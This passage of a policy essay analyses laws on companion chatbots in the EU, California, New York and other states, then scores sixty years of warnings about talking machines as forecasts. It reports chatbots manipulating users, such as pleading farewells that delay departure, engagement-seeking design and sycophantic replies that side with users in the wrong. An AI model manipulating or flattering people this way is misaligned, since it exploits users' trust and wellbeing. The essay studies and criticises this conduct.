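Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander's principles of 1999 asked designers not to misinform people in order to persuade them. Article 5 of the AI Act has turned part of this into a prohibition, in force since February 2025, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover. A system breaks the main rule if all of these are true:

1. It uses subliminal techniques, or purposefully manipulative or deceptive ones.
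2. The aim or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. As a result, someone takes a decision that they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

The chatbot farewells that De Freitas and colleagues tested show how much the fourth condition excludes. "Please don't leave, I need you!" is manipulative in the ordinary sense, but it delayed people by well under a minute on average. The line is probably legal unless a regulator can show that such messages add up to serious harm for some users. A second ban, which also requires significant harm, covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic situation, but not loneliness by itself.

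Without the threshold, the ban might cover ordinary advertising. But the threshold works better for a single terrible decision than for a habit that grows gradually.

An early draft of California's SB 243, which Legiplex reproduces, would have required operators to take reasonable steps to keep chatbots from rewarding users at unpredictable intervals, as slot machines do, or encouraging them to use the chatbot more. Legislators removed that requirement. Similar limits for minors have since appeared elsewhere. Tobey and colleagues list restrictions on points, rewards and emotional manipulation among the usual provisions of the newer state laws. Adam's Law will also require reasonable measures to stop chatbots from discouraging children from taking breaks. This covers emotional appeals made when a child tries to leave, without requiring proof of harm.

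### Weizenbaum's prohibition, with McCarthy's exception

Nearly half a century after *Computer Power and Human Reason*, some American states began to keep machines out of therapy. Under an Illinois law of August 2025, only licensed professionals may provide therapy. They may use AI for paperwork, but not to make therapeutic decisions or conduct therapeutic conversations with clients. The law exempts self-help materials that do not claim to be therapy, which addresses one of the awkward questions about Weizenbaum's rule. By September 2026, Nevada, Utah, Delaware, Maine, Tennessee, Rhode Island and Vermont also had laws on mental health chatbots, though some of these restrict only what a chatbot may claim to be.

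Legislators mostly worried that the machines were unqualified and might hurt people, whereas Weizenbaum thought a machine should not be a therapist even if it did the job well. Adam's Law requires reasonable measures to prevent a companion chatbot from trying to diagnose or treat a child, unless the chatbot is designed for that purpose and the Food and Drug Administration regulates it as a medical device. This is much closer to McCarthy's position. Illinois is closer to Weizenbaum's, because a chatbot there could not practise alone however well it had done in trials.

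People who cannot get a therapist have the most reason to object to the Illinois rule, though their objection would be stronger if studies of therapy chatbots showed a larger pooled benefit. The law also seems unlikely to change what most of them do, because ChatGPT is not marketed as a therapist and people confide in it anyway.

Weizenbaum's objection to computers serving as judges has fared worse than his objection to computers serving as therapists. The EU AI Act allows systems that help judges interpret facts and law, but classes them as high-risk and places extra obligations on their makers.

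### Children first

Italy's data protection authority was the first regulator to act against a companion app. In February 2023 it ordered Replika's maker, Luka, to stop processing Italian users' data, partly because the app did not check ages. Mills reports that Luka restricted the app's romantic features that month under regulatory pressure, and that the authority fined the company €5 million in 2025, again partly for inadequate age checks. If Mills is right about the pressure, an order meant largely to protect children contributed to the loss that adult users mourned on Reddit.

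California's legislators wanted a much stricter law in 2025 than they got. AB 1064 would have prohibited offering minors a companion chatbot that was foreseeably capable of certain harms, such as encouraging self-harm. Governor Newsom vetoed it, arguing that it could amount to a total ban on minors' use. His objection was sound as a reading of the bill's text, since almost any language model can produce almost any sentence if a user tries for long enough. But he assumed that a ban would be worse than the risk, and within weeks Character.AI announced that it would bar under-18s itself. Connecticut has since adopted a rule much like the one Newsom vetoed. If companies respond by excluding teenagers there, that would support his prediction about its effect.

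Adam's Law tries to make the product safer instead. Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Adam's Law*, explain that an operator must either determine every user's age or give everyone the children's version. From July 2027, that version will have these defaults, which only a parent can change:

- no memory of earlier conversations, with some exceptions for older teenagers
- no push notifications
- at most one hour in a single session and two hours a day

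If the operator finds a credible and imminent threat of suicide, it must notify a linked parent or give the child a direct way to reach a crisis line. Prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 for each child affected by a negligent violation and $15,000 for an intentional one, and families can sue over actual harm.

TechNet objected that these limits would apply equally to a 17-year-old using a general assistant for schoolwork. The complaint is reasonable, because the law covers any chatbot that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship, whatever purpose its maker sells it for. But a narrower definition would exempt the general chatbots where most companion use happens, including the one Adam Raine used.

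Age checks also burden adults, who have to prove their age. Under California's system, a phone or computer can send apps an age bracket without revealing who the user is. For websites, the state's proposed regulations would accept a face scan or an identity document, but not the user's own statement of their age.

Other governments have proposed broader measures. The GUARD Act, which two US senators introduced in October 2025, would ban AI companions for minors. In December 2025, China's internet regulator published draft rules on human-like AI services that would require a reminder after two hours of continuous use and a guardian's consent before a minor could use an emotional companion. The draft would also forbid companies to design these services with the goal of making users dependent or replacing their social contact. This ban would cover users of any age, while no American state companion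 law goes that far for adults.

### Limits on simulated feeling

Sparrow thought nobody should sell lonely people a machine that pretended to love them. In 2026 two states adopted a version of this view for children. Adam's Law will require reasonable measures to stop a chatbot from claiming to a child that it is human, conscious or capable of emotion, from simulating romantic interest, and from encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support.

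New York's law goes further. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 28 October, according to Brinsa's *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (2026), and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026) prohibits operators from providing certain chatbot features to anyone they have not determined to be an adult. These include replies suggesting that the chatbot is alive or feels human emotions, replies implying a personal relationship with the user, flattery, emotional appeals, and replies framed as the chatbot's own opinions. Each violation can cost up to $25,000.

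Some of New York's law is badly drafted. It discourages chatbots from expressing opinions, such as telling a student "I think your second paragraph is weak", and this could make them more agreeable. It also prohibits a chatbot from using personal information, including facts about a user's mental health, that it learned in an earlier session or more than 12 hours before. Read literally, this means that if a girl mentions suicide on Monday, the chatbot must not take it into account on Wednesday. California's restriction on memory has an exception for information needed to keep a child safe, and New York's should have one too.

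Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbots For Minors To Face New Restrictions in NY Bill* reports that technology and business groups opposed New York's bill. One common objection was to the rules on flattery. In *New York’s AI chatbot law could change how adults use AI, too*, Popular AI (2026) asks where ordinary encouragement ends and prohibited flattery begins, which New York's text does not specify. In California, business groups called an earlier proposed ban on "excessively sycophantic" replies subjective and hard to apply. The final law instead prohibits "excessive praise or flattery that is disproportionate to the context."

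The new wording is easier to understand, but it misses much of the danger. The models in Cheng's research sided with people who were in the wrong, and a chatbot can do that in a dry tone. The earlier draft came closer to the real problem by defining sycophancy as validating a user's preferences with the main purpose or effect of keeping them engaged. The business groups were right that this draft was vague, but the state did not have to regulate compliments instead. Researchers can measure agreement against a human benchmark, so a regulator could have set a numerical standard.

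### Testing by outsiders

Companies can release a companion chatbot without an independent trial, as long as it makes no medical claims. In their letter of December 2025, the 42 attorneys general asked companies to test their models for sycophantic and delusional replies before release. They also asked companies to let academics and civil society groups evaluate the models before release and publish their findings without the company's permission.

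California will require less than this. From July 2027, an operator must assess the risks to children before releasing a new or substantially changed chatbot, but it does the assessment itself. Independent audits start only in 2029 and then usually take place every two years. The auditor checks whether the operator has policies and follows them, which is useful but doesn't show how the chatbot affects children.

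Companies with revenue under $500 million a year are exempt from the audits until 2032. Character.AI, whose product did the most to prompt this wave of legislation, earned less than $64 million in 2025 and would have been exempt.

The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) sets out opponents' objections to audits. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce called audits expensive and ineffective, and said that in Europe they had become a continuous loop. A startup group said small firms would bear a disproportionate cost. TechNet noted that legislators had already removed an audit requirement from SB 243 after companies explained the burden. It also argued that audits would expose confidential information and would not necessarily make products safer than good internal testing would.

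The point about small firms is fair, but a small firm can have a great many lonely users, so a threshold based on the number of users would have made more sense. The point about internal testing is hard to accept after the GPT-4o update, which OpenAI released despite its own testers' unease. An outside evaluator with no product to launch might have given that unease more weight.

A better objection to full trials is that they take too long. Companies change their models every few weeks, so they cannot run a year-long study of loneliness before every update. But a test of how often a model endorses a forged signature takes an afternoon.

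### A register nobody can read

The attorneys general also asked companies to log incidents publicly. The version of SB 1119 that the Assembly committee analysed in July 2026 would have let anyone report an incident to an operator and read the other reports. The final text still lets people report incidents but no longer gives them access to the reports. Earlier drafts also required the state's attorney general to publish an annual report on the audits, but successive summaries on CalMatters show that this requirement was dropped. That leaves a channel for complaints to the attorney general, confidential audit reports, and a short public summary that each operator writes about its own audit.

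From July 2027, SB 243 requires operators to report how many times they referred users to a crisis service in the previous year, and the state will publish the data. The counts will be hard to interpret, because a company's total could rise if it had more users, if more of its users were in danger, or if it became better at noticing those who were.

The business coalition argued that publishing internal risk analyses would make staff less candid and invite lawsuits. The concern has some merit, since employees do write differently when they expect a plaintiff's lawyer to read their work. Aviation has addressed this problem since 1976 by letting pilots and other staff report safety problems confidentially to a NASA programme, which removes identifying details and makes the reports public. A similar programme for chatbots would protect candour and give researchers a source of information besides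 lawsuits and news stories.

### Loyalty and voluntary standards

Balkin argued that online companies holding sensitive information should be "information fiduciaries", with duties similar to those of doctors and lawyers. These professionals know more than their clients and learn their clients' secrets, so the law forbids them to use that position against the client. The argument applies better to companion chatbots than to the services he had in mind, because people tell chatbots things they would once have told only a doctor or a friend.

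The best-known opponents are two other law professors, Lina Khan and David Pozen, who argued in 2019 that a company cannot be loyal to its users when its directors owe duties to shareholders and its income depends on advertising. This objection is serious against a business funded by targeted advertising but weaker against a subscription app, since doctors are also paid by the people they must be loyal to. The harder question for a companion is what loyalty would require. A loyal friend might tell a lonely man to close the app and call his sister, and the man might reasonably reply that this is his own business.

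Tobey and colleagues did not find a duty of loyalty among the main provisions of state companion laws. California considered a more modest duty in one version of Adam's Law, which would have required operators to ensure that a chatbot posed no unreasonable risk of certain harms to minors. Legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. Without it, a company that follows every specific rule faces less legal risk if its chatbot harms a child in a way the rules don't cover.

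Standards bodies have addressed some of the same concerns. BS 8611, a British guide to the ethical design of robots from 2016, treats deception and excessive attachment as hazards to assess, like sharp edges. IEEE 7014, from 2024, covers machines that imitate empathy. Neither met much opposition, probably because both are voluntary. They could still matter if a court asked what a careful manufacturer would have done.

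### What explains adoption?

Technical ease alone explains little about when safeguards were adopted. Sony could have printed on AIBO's box in 1999 that the dog felt nothing, but no law required it. Disclosure spread only after chatbots became good enough for people to mistake them for human beings. Part of the delay was reasonable, because a general disclosure rule in 2010 would have applied to very little. Ease may help explain which rules states chose once they decided to act. All 12 state companion laws require a notice and a crisis-line number, both of which are simple to provide.

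Publicized deaths explain the timing in the United States much better. The suit over Sewell Setzer's death was filed in October 2024, New York acted the following May, and by 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbots, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026). In California, the Office of Assemblymember Wicks (2026) quoted a co-author of the bills who called Adam Raine's death "a warning". A sponsor of New York's second law also cited Raine. But deaths do not explain the European rules or California's 2018 law. The European Commission proposed both the ban on manipulation and the disclosure rule in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and the 2018 law was about sales and elections.

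The deaths also explain why the newest rules protect children but change little for adults. An executive order of December 2025 may be another reason. It set up a federal task force to challenge state AI laws, a step Nelson Mullins describes as creating a period of uncertainty. It also called for a national law that would override state AI laws but not the states' child-safety rules.

Legislators tended to remove the safeguards that would have cost sellers the most. SB 243 lost its audits, its limits on encouraging use, and its reminders for most adults. Adam's Law lost its general duty of safety, and its audits became less frequent and started later. Companies did not oppose everything. OpenAI and Common Sense Media jointly proposed a California ballot measure on children and chatbots, but dropped it after other groups objected to a company writing its own rules. In CalChamber's *SB 1119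 (Padilla) Companion Chatbots* (2026), the business coalition called the bill "an important step in the right direction" while opposing the version under consideration.

Two facts count against an explanation based only on sellers' costs. First, California adopted a limit of two hours a day, which directly reduces how much a child can use the product, over the industry's objections. Second, some of the savings went to the state. Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 1119 (Padilla)* (2026) warned that the annual public report on audits would bring the attorney general "major costs annually", so legislators may have dropped the report to save public money rather than to please anyone.

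## Scoring the warnings, and what the score says about forecasting

Anyone can make sixty years of warnings look prophetic or foolish by choosing which ones to quote and how generously to read them. Scoring them fairly requires writing down a rule before looking at any particular warning.

### A rule for scoring

A prediction counts only if it names a harm, the people who will suffer it, and a condition under which it will happen. Harm here includes misjudgment and exploitation as well as injury. Each prediction that counts gets one of five verdicts:

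- Borne out: the condition came about, and good evidence shows that the harm followed.
- Partly borne out: good evidence supports some of the prediction but not the rest.
- Not borne out: the condition came about, and the harm did not follow.
- Undecided: the condition has not come about, or the evidence is too weak either way.
- Untestable: the wording gives no idea what would count against it.

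The verdict applies to what the critic actually predicted, not to a version that someone has improved since.

This rule leaves out some good forecasts. The Sharkeys were only a little early about convincing machine conversation, and Altman's forecast of superhuman persuasion has come true, at least in typed conversation. Both predicted what machines would be able to do without naming a harm.

| Year | Made by | Prediction | Verdict | Main reason |
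|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1966 | Weizenbaum | People who use a program that hides its lack of understanding will believe it more than they should | Borne out | Quiz takers scored 55% when a language model argued for wrong answers, against 70% alone |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum | Short use of a simple program can cause powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people | Not borne out | The reported delusions involve language models, not simple programs |
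| 1976 | Weizenbaum | Patients of a machine therapist will come to see themselves as objects | Undecided | Trials have measured patients' negative thoughts, but not this |
| 1976 | Weizenbaum | Machine therapy will give a whole culture a poorer idea of what humans are | Untestable | The harm has no agreed sign |
| 1999 | Berdichevsky and Neuenschwander | People who would suspect a salesman will not notice when a machine misinforms them | Partly borne out | A language model misled people more than human persuaders did, but perhaps only because it argued better |
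| 2006 | Turkle | After several generations of computer culture, authenticity will lose its value | Undecided | Too little time has passed |
| 2006 | Sparrow and Sparrow | Where robots enter aged care, managers will cut staff and residents will have less human contact | Not borne out | Robot pets came in as an extra activity and did not replace staff |
| 2010 | Sharkey and Sharkey | Children whom robots bring up almost alone will form insecure or disordered attachments | Undecided | Nobody has brought up children this way |
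| By 2011 | Scheutz | Someone could exploit an owner's affection for a household robot to sell things | Partly borne out | Fraudsters exploit affection with chatbots, not household robots |
| 2020 | Kokotajlo | Persuasion tools will cause a modest decline in society's ability to reason together | Untestable | The decline has no agreed measure |
| 2023 | Østergaard | Chatbots may cause delusions in people prone to psychosis | Partly borne out | Psychiatrists have reported cases but cannot show that chatbots caused them |

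One of the 11 predictions was borne out, three were partly borne out and two were not. Three are undecided and two are untestable.

The verdict on the Sparrows is the easiest to dispute. They doubted that robots would soon be able to lift or wash anyone, so a defender could say that they were warning only about robots that can. The verdict should then be "undecided", because that condition has not been met. But they also wrote that managers would "inevitably" use robots to replace staff, and robots have been in care homes for more than 20 years. The popular version of their fear, that robots would widely replace human carers, has not come true so far.

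Weizenbaum's claim about culture cannot be tested as he put it. Attitude surveys could test a narrower version, but researchers would first have to agree on which answers would show a poorer idea of human beings.

### One row in full

Whether a prediction counts depends heavily on its exact wording. Weizenbaum's prediction about delusions counts because he specified the harm (delusional thinking), the people affected (normal users), and the condition (brief use of a program like ELIZA).

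People have been trying ELIZA and its many copies for decades, so the condition has been met, but delusions do not seem to have followed. Weizenbaum's secretary knew she was typing to a program, and participants in the 2025 Turing test usually picked the human over ELIZA. The delusions that psychiatrists began to report that year involved language models, so they are poor evidence that short exposure to a simple program causes delusions.

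If Weizenbaum meant only that people became emotionally involved with the program, he was right. But the prediction would then not qualify for a score, because involvement is not in itself a harm.

If we replace "simple program" with "language model" and "quite normal people" with "people prone to psychosis", Weizenbaum's prediction becomes Østergaard's, which has partly come true. A reader in 2026 can easily make both changes without noticing, and so credit Weizenbaum with foreseeing the effects of language models, which he never described.

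### Why the remembered record looks too good

Suppose critics made 40 predictions about talking machines and 8 came true. Fifty years later, people remember those 8 and only 2 of the others. The critics' accuracy would then appear to be 80% instead of 20%.

In this example, people remember every true prediction but only 2 of the 32 false ones. A true prediction is therefore 16 times as likely to be remembered as a false one, so the odds that a prediction is true are 1 to 4 among all predictions but 4 to 1 among the remembered ones.

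The table above has the same problem, because it includes only predictions by people whom later writers still discuss. A researcher could estimate the real success rate by scoring every warning in all the articles about talking computers that a few newspapers published in 1975, 1985 and 1995. Defenders are selective too, as in Slack's list of inventions that people wrongly feared, which includes only failed warnings that people remember.

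Even a random sample of this size would prove little. Only six of the predictions have a verdict for or against them. One succeeded fully, three succeeded partly, and two failed. Counting the partial successes as successes gives four out of six, which is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 22% to 96%.

Hindsight makes the scoring even less reliable. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff had people read about a nineteenth-century war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, then estimate how likely each of four outcomes had been. People told beforehand which outcome occurred rated it as more likely than other people did, even when he asked them to answer as if they didn't know. Someone who knows about the psychosis cases will likewise tend to read Weizenbaum's sentence as predicting them, and someone who knows that care robots never caught on may read the Sparrows'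 condition in the way that makes the Sparrows wrong. If two people scored the warnings separately using the same written rule, their disagreements would at least show which verdicts depend on the reader.

A careless scorer can also treat an open question as settled. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor of AI incidents. One entry, *AI Companions Linked to Increased Loneliness and Poorer Well-Being* (2026), classes Stanford's research on Character.AI users as a case in which chatbot use "has directly led to psychological harm". But the participants chose how much to use the app, so the research cannot show that the app caused the harm. The OECD warns readers not to treat the monitor's entries as its official view.

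### Missing dates and loose wording

None of the 11 predictions includes a year. Turkle's "several generations" comes closest. A prediction without a deadline can come true at any time, and until it does, its author can always say it is too early to judge.

A forecast with a deadline still can't be scored if nobody can find out the answer. MaxR (2021), in *What will be the largest customer base of a single romantic AI*, asked users of Metaculus, a forecasting website, how many customers the most popular romantic AI companion would have before 2025. The combined forecast was 5.84 million. In February 2025 the site declared the result "Ambiguous", so none of the 83 forecasters was judged right or wrong. Companies did not have to publish their customer numbers.

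Precise wording can also rule out an apparent success, even when the event is much like the one people cared about. For *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 50% chance by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models. The institute did not count this because Anthropic had already released the models. That was the right decision, since forecasters need to know in advance what they are predicting.

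### How other early warnings turned out

Warnings about health and the environment have a longer record, though much of it has the same bias. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of case studies. Cambridge Network describes the first, from 2001, as covering concerns that people did not take seriously enough at the time and that later proved justified. Officials can learn from such cases how to recognize a true warning sooner, but not how often warnings are true, because the agency mostly chose warnings that were.

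The second collection also examines false alarms. Its researchers reviewed the literature and interviewed authorities on regulation to find cases where critics said that governments had regulated a risk that turned out not to need it. *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health* reports that they found 88. The researchers concluded that the regulation had been unnecessary in only four: US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern leaf corn blight. According to the European Environment Agency, most of the others were real risks, open questions, choices between one risk and another, or alarms that had not led to regulation.

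The researchers began with 88 alleged false alarms, not a sample of all warnings, so their figure of under 5% does not measure how often warnings prove false. Their count also leaves out any false alarm that governments ignored. The fear that robots would replace carers would not qualify, for example, because no government banned care robots. The count does support the narrower claim that people who cite a past alarm as needless are often wrong about that case.

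A better method is to start with the warnings. In *True Warnings and False Alarms*, Mazur examined 31 health warnings from the 1950s and 1960s, on subjects from fluoridation to the pesticide DDT, with 30 to 50 years of hindsight. He looked for features noticeable at the outset that separated true warnings from false ones, such as who raised the alarm, what biases its backers had and how the media covered it. The same method would suit warnings about talking machines, since the early ones are now at least as old as the health warnings were when Mazur studied them.

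Waiting for a better record also has risks. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), the British scholar David Collingridge described a dilemma. A new technology is easy to change, but people cannot yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they can, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive. Companion chatbots fit this pattern. A limit on chatbots pleading with users who say goodbye would have been easy to impose when Replika was released in 2017, but De Freitas and colleagues did not measure the problem until 2025, when millions of people were using such apps.

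It can therefore make sense to act on a warning that is probably false. If one warning in five is true, as in the example of the 40 predictions, and a true one means $100 million of harm, a safeguard that prevents half of that harm saves $10 million on average (0.2 × 0.5 × $100 million). It is worth adopting for $2 million, but not for $30 million, even though it will be unnecessary four times out of five. A ban on machine therapists needs stronger evidence than a notice that a chatbot is a machine, because the notice costs very little and the ban could do patients a lot of harm.

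Forecasts about AI itself have done badly on dates. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) examines five examples, including the 1956 Dartmouth conference that launched the field and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's attack on it. Armstrong's summary of the results was that experts were generally overconfident and poor at judging when AI would reach a given stage. Five famous cases are also a selected sample, but he noted that the finding about dates agreed with earlier studies of expert competence.

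In recent years forecasters have tended to underestimate AI progress. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 people, some of them experts and others "superforecasters" with exceptional records of accurate prediction. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports how they did on the 38 questions whose answers are now known. AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome the experts had given a probability of 8.6% and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across all 38 questions, individual forecasters did no better than the simple rules of assuming no change or assuming that the current trend would continue. Critics who warn about what more capable machines would do may therefore have less time to prepare than most experts expect.

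### What the critics foresaw

The table gives some support to the idea that the critics understood people better than they understood technology. Five of the predictions are about how individuals respond to a machine: whether they believe it, lose touch with reality or let someone exploit their affection. One of these was borne out, three were partly borne out and one failed. The other six are about slower changes in patients, children, institutions or whole cultures, and none of them was even partly borne out.

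But five of those six are undecided or untestable, and only the Sparrows' prediction failed. Researchers can measure in an afternoon whether someone believes a false claim, but finding out how a culture changes takes decades. We can't yet tell whether the critics were just as right about the slow changes.

The critics were less successful at predicting what kind of product people would use. Scheutz and the Sharkeys had robots in mind, and Weizenbaum programs that would treat patients in clinics. Most companion use now happens on general assistants such as ChatGPT.

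Most of the critics did not try to predict timing, so it is too harsh to call them bad at it. The Sharkeys did give dates for convincing conversation, and they were close. The least accurate dates came from people who wanted robots to succeed, such as the Japanese official who in 2009 expected robot nurses within five years.

Care robots surprised people by hardly spreading, and AI companions by spreading very fast. Common Sense Media's *Nearly 3 in 4 Teens Have Used AI Companions* describes a technology less than three years old that most American teenagers had already tried. People who forecast AI for a living or as a hobby also find its reception hard to predict. According to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the combined forecast for 2025 was about right on test scores, but too low on revenue growth and too high on how prominent a public issue AI would be.

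The limited record suggests that warnings about how people respond to a machine deserve more weight than warnings about what society will do with it. People's responses also seem to carry over from one product to the next. Turkle's research on Furbies and Fogg and Nass's research on flattery both described responses that people later had to chatbots. A regulator could have learned something useful from either without guessing the eventual product.

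### Forecasts of AI companionship

The best current forecasts of AI companionship come from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel of 339 experts, who include computer scientists, economists, people in the AI industry and policy specialists (Murphy, Rosenberg et al., *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). One question was what share of American adults would report using AI for companionship at least once a day. The starting point was 6%, from a July 2025 poll by the AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research.

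| Date | Median expert's forecast | Middle half of experts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2028 | 10% | 8–15% |
| 1 January 2031 | 15% | 11–25% |
| 1 January 2041 | 30% | 16–40% |

One expert in ten expected the figure for 2041 to be above 60%, while the general public's median forecast was 20%. Forecasters who gave high figures cited loneliness, heavy use by teenagers, and assistants already built into phones, cars and glasses. Those who gave low figures expected stigma, a preference for human company, or new regulation after suicides linked to chatbots. One forecaster thought use would level off at about a quarter of adults because about the same share go to therapy. Murphy and colleagues suggest that the therapy figure may include people who only take medication for their mental health.

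This question has rules for deciding the answer, unlike the warnings in the table. The institute will use the most recent reliable, nationally representative poll of American adults from the 12 months before each date. If there is none, it will survey at least 1,000 adults itself.

Even so, the answer could depend on which poll the institute uses. AP-NORC let respondents decide what "companionship" meant. Under its rules, the institute also accepts polls that ask about emotional support, social interaction or simulated relationships. AP-NORC's 6% for daily use was higher than Pew Research Center's 4% for any companionship use, while Elon University (2026) found 27% using a broader definition. Verasight's *Few Americans have used AI companion apps* (May 2026) reported that 35% had tried a companion app and 8% were frequent users. A poll that includes emotional support could reach 15% years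 before one that asks only about companionship.

The forecasts also concern use rather than harm. The panel came closer to Turkle's concern in spring 2026, when it considered how AI would affect people's ability to form meaningful relationships over the next 20 years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that 68.4% of experts, 66.7% of the public and 50.9% of superforecasters expected this ability to decline. In an earlier Pew survey, which Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reproduces, only 22% of AI experts and 7% of American adults thought AI would have a positive effect on personal relationships.

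This agreement is striking, especially as the experts were more optimistic than the public about most other subjects. But it is agreement about an opinion, and nobody will be able to say in 2046 whether the majority was right unless someone specifies how to measure the ability to form relationships.

Well-being can be measured, at least roughly. The panel has also forecast the world's average answer to a Gallup question asking people to rate their lives from 0 to 10. The average was 5.44 in 2025, and most groups of forecasters expected about 5.5 to 5.6 by 2040, however fast AI advanced (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*). A world average would barely show the effect of companion chatbots, though, so a useful forecast about them needs a narrower measure.

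### Rewriting Turkle's warning

Turkle's 2006 prediction can be turned into a scorable forecast. The right-hand column uses the panel's measure of companionship as the condition and a question from Common Sense Media's 2025 survey as the measure of harm.

| Part | Turkle's version | A version someone could score |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | Authenticity loses its value | Teenagers choose an AI over a person for important or serious conversations |
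| People | Later generations | Americans aged 13 to 17 |
| Condition | Several generations of computer culture | At least 15% of American adults use AI for companionship daily by 1 January 2031 |
| Deadline | None | 31 December 2031 |
| Evidence | None | A survey that repeats the 2025 question and sampling method |
| Threshold | None | More than half have done so, up from a third in 2025 |
| Probability | None | Each forecaster gives one |

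If the condition is not met, nobody gets a score. If it is met, a common scoring method is the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast probability and the result. The result is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, and lower scores are better. A critic who gave a probability of 80% would score 0.04 if more than half of teenagers had chosen an AI, and 0.64 if they had not. A sceptic who gave 20% would score 0.64 in the first case and 0.04 in the second.

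Eleven old warnings would be too few to rank Weizenbaum, Turkle and Sparrow as forecasters, even if every warning had included a date and a probability. Suppose that many events each have a 70% chance of happening. Someone who always says 70% will beat someone who always says 60% by an average of only 0.01 per question on the Brier score, while luck will typically move the difference on a single question by about nine times as much. The better forecaster would need more than 300 questions to be clearly ahead.

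The rewritten forecast is also narrower than Turkle's warning. A rise above half would show that AI was taking over some serious conversations, but it would not show that anyone was worse off, because a teenager who asks an AI about something embarrassing may still value friends as much as ever. A forecast of harm would have to name an outcome such as loneliness. For example, it might predict that by the end of 2032 a randomized trial lasting at least a year will find that access to an AI companion makes people lonelier by at least 0.1 standard deviations. Unless someone ran that trial, with thousands of participants, the forecast would have no answer, like the Metaculus question.
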